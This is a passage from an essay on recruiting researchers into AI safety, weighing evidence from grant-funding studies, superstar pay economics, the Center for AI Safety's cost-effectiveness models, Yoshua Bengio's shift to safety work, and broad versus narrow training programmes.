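A star's observed impact can therefore be much larger than their counterfactual impact, the difference they make compared with what would have happened without them. This weakens the argument from output, because other people took over much of the work. It gives some support to the argument from control, because eminent scientists seem to affect which ideas a field pursues even when they don't control its funding.

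Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warned against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Experimental work on the most advanced AI systems is more like particle physics than like the work of a typical medical laboratory. Outsiders cannot easily take over a research programme they cannot afford to run.

### Just above and below the funding line

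Researchers can measure the effect of early luck by comparing grant applicants who scored just above a funding line with those who scored just below it. The two groups are nearly the same, so later differences between them mostly reflect the award.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* applies this test to a Dutch programme for recent PhD graduates, which received just over 4,000 proposals from 2002 to 2008, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018). Over the next eight years, narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much research funding as narrow losers, a gap of €180,000. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the gap to winners having more resources for further applications and to losers giving up. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports the same pattern across more than 100,000 applications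 to 14 programmes in four countries, largely because earlier winners applied more often.

These studies measured money, whereas *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) measured the quality of later papers, as far as citations can show it. It compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a large grant from the US National Institutes of Health with 623 who had similar records but narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. A single near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system by more than 10%. Yet those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and in the first five years afterward 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

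Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-miss group did better only because the setback had driven out its weaker scientists. They removed winners with many papers but few hits until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. The near-miss group still did better, which suggests that some of its members improved after the setback. In another comparison, applicants who had scored well above the line started with better records than the near-miss group, but the two groups did about equally well over the next ten years.

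Early luck thus affects who has funding and who stays in research, but in the American data it did not improve the winners' papers. This counts against the view that records diverge only because success brings resources. Because luck affects who stays, a list of established scientists leaves out people who were just as promising but missed one grant, so a narrow rejection is a poor reason for a recruiter to pass someone over.

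### Large pay gaps from small differences

The enormous sums that companies pay a few AI researchers don't necessarily show that these people are vastly better than their colleagues, as Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains. By its rough estimates, annual pay runs from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a superstar at a leading company. The essay applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea of the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. The effect occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. A popular musician meets both conditions, unlike a plumber, who can serve only one customer at a time.

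AI research meets the first condition because one improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users. Epoch AI argues that it also meets the second, because computing power limits the number of experiments. If a company can run ten large experiments at once, a superstar might get insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers wouldn't help if they all got the same two insights. The superstar would be only 1.5 times as productive, but the company couldn't get the third insight without the superstar.

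The example depends on that overlap. If two very good researchers each got insights from two of the ten experiments independently, they would together expect 10 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.6 insights, more than the superstar alone. How much a small edge is worth therefore depends on how differently researchers think, and nobody has measured that well. Epoch AI acknowledges that researcher quality is hard to quantify and that top researchers' pay also reflects their trade secrets and management skills.

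Similarly, a commenter on Daniel and Todd's forum post argued that a publisher needs the best available author for an economics textbook, because almost nobody buys the tenth-best one, but a local landscaping company doesn't need the world's best landscaper. Safety research includes both kinds of work. Deciding which experiment gets scarce computing time is like writing the textbook, while running many separate tests of existing systems is closer to landscaping.

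### Whether elites need average researchers

The Ortega hypothesis holds that research advances mainly through the combined efforts of average scientists. If top researchers instead built only on one another's work, a field could concentrate on them and lose little. Researchers test the hypothesis by checking whose work influential papers cite.

*Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey of thousands of authors about papers they had cited. Highly cited papers were more likely to have changed what respondents worked on or how they did it. The most cited 10% of papers may receive half of all citations, and the survey suggests that their share of influence is even larger, which is evidence against the Ortega hypothesis. But when respondents had no clear signs of a paper's status, they did not see large differences in quality among their references. They also read highly cited papers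 more carefully and often found them through social connections. Some of the influence may therefore come from status, and other papers might have had similar influence if more people had read them closely.

Citations also miss much of what ordinary researchers contribute. An influential paper rarely cites the failed experiments that helped its authors avoid a dead end, or the people who maintained the software it used. An eminent scientist's paper may also depend on a dozen obscure papers that no other paper cites.

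Scientists who are not among the most productive also write many highly cited articles. *Are the authors of highly cited articles also the most productive ones?* (2018) compares the most productive scientists in one country with the rest. The most productive scientists wrote 32.9% of the highly cited articles without the others, and the others wrote 36.5% without them. A recruiter who approached only the most productive scientists would have missed everyone who wrote that 36.5%.

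## What recruitment into AI safety has shown

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of recruitment. In 2023 it published models of seven programmes, four for students and three for working machine-learning researchers. Hendrycks gave the modellers general guidance at the start and made a few checks later.

Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist who has average ability for the machine-learning community and is at the peak of their productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The modellers converted all other research into this unit. For each participant, they calculated

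role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) d*t*

over 60 years, first with the programme and then without it, and took the difference as the benefit. Under "role", a professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one. The time discount is 20% a year, so a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now (1/0.8⁸ ≈ 6). Eight years is roughly how long a third-year undergraduate would take to finish a doctorate.

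For comparison, the modellers also priced two hypothetical grants. One would pay a scientist for a year, and the other would pay a PhD student for five years. Both recipients, assumed to have ten times the average ability, would switch from a topic with little bearing on safety to trojans, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | The same, if a PhD student counts as half a scientist |
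|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | 29,000–145,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 3,300–16,500 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | 390–1,950 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 340–1,700 |
| Grant to a star scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 140–700 |
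| Grant to a star PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | about 175 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | 19–95 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | 4.7–24 |

The programmes for professionals scored higher mainly because they cost so little per person, about $15 for the social event. But 150 QARYs across roughly 312 expected attendees is about half a year of extra research each, and the modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A commenter found that hard to believe. The modellers had asked practitioners how much each programme changed what people worked on, then adjusted the answers for consistency, and they admitted this method was not robust. The figure of 29,000 therefore depends largely on a guess about how much one evening changes someone's career.

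### Is a scientist worth ten PhD students?

One of the modellers said in an online discussion that the models count an average scientist as about ten times "the average PhD at graduation". A commenter looked for this factor of ten in the code and found every ability variable set to one. The models apply the factor through separate settings for a researcher's role. In an example in *Parameters*, a page of the project's documentation, a professor counts as ten scientists.

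The published results also fit a weight of one tenth for PhD students. The modeller's rough calculation for the star PhD student was

100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5,

where 100 is ability times relevance, the first 0.5 is a student's productivity compared with their eventual peak, 0.1 is the role, 5 is the number of years, and the last 0.5 is the time discount. More exact inputs give 8.7. Without the 0.1, the answer would be about 87.

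A PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist only during the doctorate. For students who took part in the conference programmes, the modellers put the expected value after graduation at about 0.67 of a scientist, since some of them will become professors. A scientist is then worth about 1.5 of these graduates, so the modeller's comment overstated the gap.

If a scientist were worth only two PhD students, the star PhD student's result would rise fivefold to 174 QARYs per $1 million, slightly more than the star scientist's 168. The seven programmes mix doctoral years with later careers, so their results would rise anywhere from not at all to fivefold. The social event and the workshop would still rank first and second. The student group would probably overtake the star scientist, because a rise of less than 20% would be enough and the modellers found that its result was the most sensitive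 to the weights for role.

Ability matters much less in these models than the 2022 argument suggests. The modellers gave every participant in the professional programmes average ability, and for the student programmes they used averages between 0.9 and 1.5. They explained that ability might vary by several orders of magnitude once people have publication records, but that nobody could be nearly so confident beforehand. Relevance ranged from 0 to 100. So on the Center for AI Safety's own assumptions, changing what researchers work on matters more than finding the best ones. Those assumptions are open to dispute, and the modellers accepted that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a result a thousandfold.

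### What changed Yoshua Bengio's mind

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is the sort of researcher Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to win over. He encountered the arguments for safety years before he acted on them. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI. He understood the argument and was glad that other people studied safety, but he carried on with his own research. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away to him, and he expected it to work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it.

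ChatGPT changed his mind. At first he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by its performance, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He began reading more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also thought about his 20-month-old grandchild.

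Hendrycks and Woodside were right that a warning alone would not persuade someone like Bengio. But his account does not mention the interesting, well-defined problems they recommended. He turned to safety because he saw what the systems could do, which no recruiter had arranged. He also described how painful it was to question the value of his life's work, which suggests that eminent researchers may be harder to persuade than students, who have less past work to question.

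Bengio went further in October 2026, when he urged people who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI, in an open letter published by Transformer (Bengio, 2026). He granted that insiders have more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He invited readers to join organizations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design.

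Bengio's letter counts against the argument from control, which says that safety-minded people should stay close to the decisions. He wrote that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own. He also accused them of failing to act on what they said, while acknowledging that shareholders, profit and competition constrain them. If he is right, even a chief executive who is persuaded of the danger may not change course, and persuading a senior researcher would achieve even less.

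Joe Benton gave a similar reason in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, told *Time* that colleagues stayed at the company because of "a kind of fatalism", thinking the race would happen anyway and trying to make their own part of it safe.

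*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. People who chose to work at Anthropic are not typical of machine-learning researchers, so their views are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Their agreement does show that concern about safety is no longer confined to people far from the most advanced systems.

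### Whether money can buy top researchers

Meta's attempt to hire top researchers with very large pay offers in the summer of 2025 tested the other half of Hendrycks and Woodside's claim. Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

Within days, four OpenAI researchers had signed with Meta: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren (Fortune, 2025). Yu had led OpenAI's perception team. Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort*, concluded that Altman had been at least partly wrong. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang, Apple's head of foundation models, with a package reportedly worth more than $200 million. It also noted that other reports disputed whether the offers included signing bonuses.

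Meta's largest offers may have failed. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted a report that none of the seven people who had left OpenAI for Meta by then had received the $300 million offer. Siegler inferred that whoever received it had turned it down. But Altman conceded in a memo that Meta had hired "a few great people".

Meta offered researchers computing power as well as pay. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that having the most computing power per researcher helped to attract the best people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The same article included a warning that Meta might struggle to keep its staff, because public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing employees feeling undervalued.

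Money can therefore move some top researchers, and the 2022 claim was too strong if it meant otherwise. But these researchers moved from one company building advanced AI to another, and they didn't have to give up their subject or accept that their earlier work might be dangerous. The safety field also could not easily match such offers. Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, about what Meta reportedly promised Pang alone.

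### How a recruit might disappoint

A researcher who excels in one area may be ordinary in another, and skill in using a method can become obsolete when the method does. Bengio's career partly supports Hendrycks and Woodside's view that people outlast techniques. He began research in 1986 and was still doing important work on neural networks decades later. LawZero is too new to show whether the same ability produces good safety research.

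The Center for AI Safety's models assume that ability carries over in full to safety research. Even a small loss would rank the star scientist's grant below the student group. If the scientist had eight times the average ability instead of ten, the grant would yield about 134 QARYs per $1 million, compared with the student group's 143.

Recruits may also end up advancing capabilities. The models cannot represent this harm, because in them research with no bearing on safety has zero value, never negative value. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) reports that some people think the safety field has done more harm than good, for example by drawing attention to the economic potential of AI.

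How serious this objection is depends on what the recruit would have done otherwise. Someone who already spends all their time making AI more capable can hardly do more damage by spending half of it on safety. But a student who learns machine learning through a safety programme and then joins a company's capabilities team might otherwise have gone into another field. The objection therefore counts more against training new top researchers than against persuading existing ones.

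Newcomers may drift away from safety even if they never work on capabilities. MATS, a leading research fellowship, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Less prestigious fellowships may well have lower rates. People who stay in AI safety may also stop working on the risks that first brought them in. The Center for AI Safety's modellers assumed that some students would move to less relevant topics after their doctorates. Programmes could reduce drift by admitting only committed applicants, but many of those applicants would have joined the field anyway, so the programmes would have less counterfactual impact.

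### Narrow or broad recruitment

The case for approaching only a few people is that the best ones are hard to replace. 80,000 Hours writes that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what employers want, and those few tend to receive several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the second-best, and employers sometimes hire no one. 80,000 Hours adds that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. A clumsy mass campaign could therefore put off the people a recruiter most wants, although 80,000 Hours thinks that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression.

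Supporters of a broad intake can point to the field's growth. By 80,000 Hours' count, the number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses with a staff of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of those people 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

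The estimate depends entirely on the 10%, which is an assumption. If BlueDot's former students make up a large part of the field, as these figures suggest, people may simply take a course once they have decided to join. Surveys by the funder Coefficient Giving offer some evidence that programmes do influence people's careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of respondents in 2023 named, without being prompted with a list, a programme or organisation that the funder supported among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25%. But the funder was evaluating its own grants, and it could not hear from people whom the programmes had put off.

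Broad recruitment has so far produced many junior researchers and too few people for almost every other role. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the organisations Kairos and Constellation that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows for all other kinds of work. The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship.

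Experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers are scarce as well. When MATS interviewed hiring managers, it found that organisations short of senior staff would take only juniors who could work with little supervision. Recruiting more juniors does not help much in that situation, and neither does recruiting a star who wants to work alone. A senior machine-learning researcher willing to supervise could make several juniors useful. But a recruiter could not identify such a person from a list of the most cited scientists, since a good research manager need not be a great researcher.

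The two methods also suit different vacancies. Broad courses can find people who would not stand out by citation count, including the organisers and managers that the field lacks. Personal approaches make more sense for the few senior researchers who could lead a team immediately, because their records are public and a poor first impression would be damaging.

### When AI systems do the research

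AI systems that can do research change the value of an exceptional recruit. In Hendrycks and Woodside's model, which multiplies eight factors, a researcher who is 1.5 times better than average on every factor achieves about 25.6 times the average. If AI gave everyone the same amount of four of them (time, collaborators, efficient collaborators and cognitive ability), the researcher's advantage would come only from drive, hardware, taste and creative ideas, and would fall to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times the average.

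The absolute gap can grow even while the ratio shrinks. If the average researcher produces one unit of output before AI, the exceptional researcher produces 24.6 units more. If AI shrinks the ratio but also makes everyone ten times as productive, the average researcher produces 10 units and the exceptional one about 51, a lead of 41. In this example, the gap widens whenever AI makes everyone more than about six times as productive. It would narrow again if AI systems also supplied good taste and original ideas.

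Hiring in 2026 fits the earlier stage, when people still choose the problems. Advances in AI have shifted demand in the safety field towards experienced researchers, and demand for junior researchers will probably keep falling. 80,000 Hours expects social and entrepreneurial skills to be hard to automate and to become more valuable, which would favour managers and organisers as much as star scientists.

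Short timelines also strengthen the case for recruiting senior researchers over training new ones. Benton wrote in September 2026 that people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years. On that timescale, a student who starts a doctorate now will not finish in time to influence how companies build those systems. The Center for AI Safety's modellers thought it plausible to discount future research by 30% a year, partly because advanced AI might arrive soon. At that rate, a year of research today is worth about 17 years of research done eight years from now, compared with about six at their usual rate of 20%.

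If AI systems eventually do most of the research, the results will depend less on human talent than on decisions about which experiments the systems run and how much computing power safety work receives. The argument from output would then be much weaker. The argument from control would remain, but it would apply to whoever makes those decisions, who might not be a researcher.
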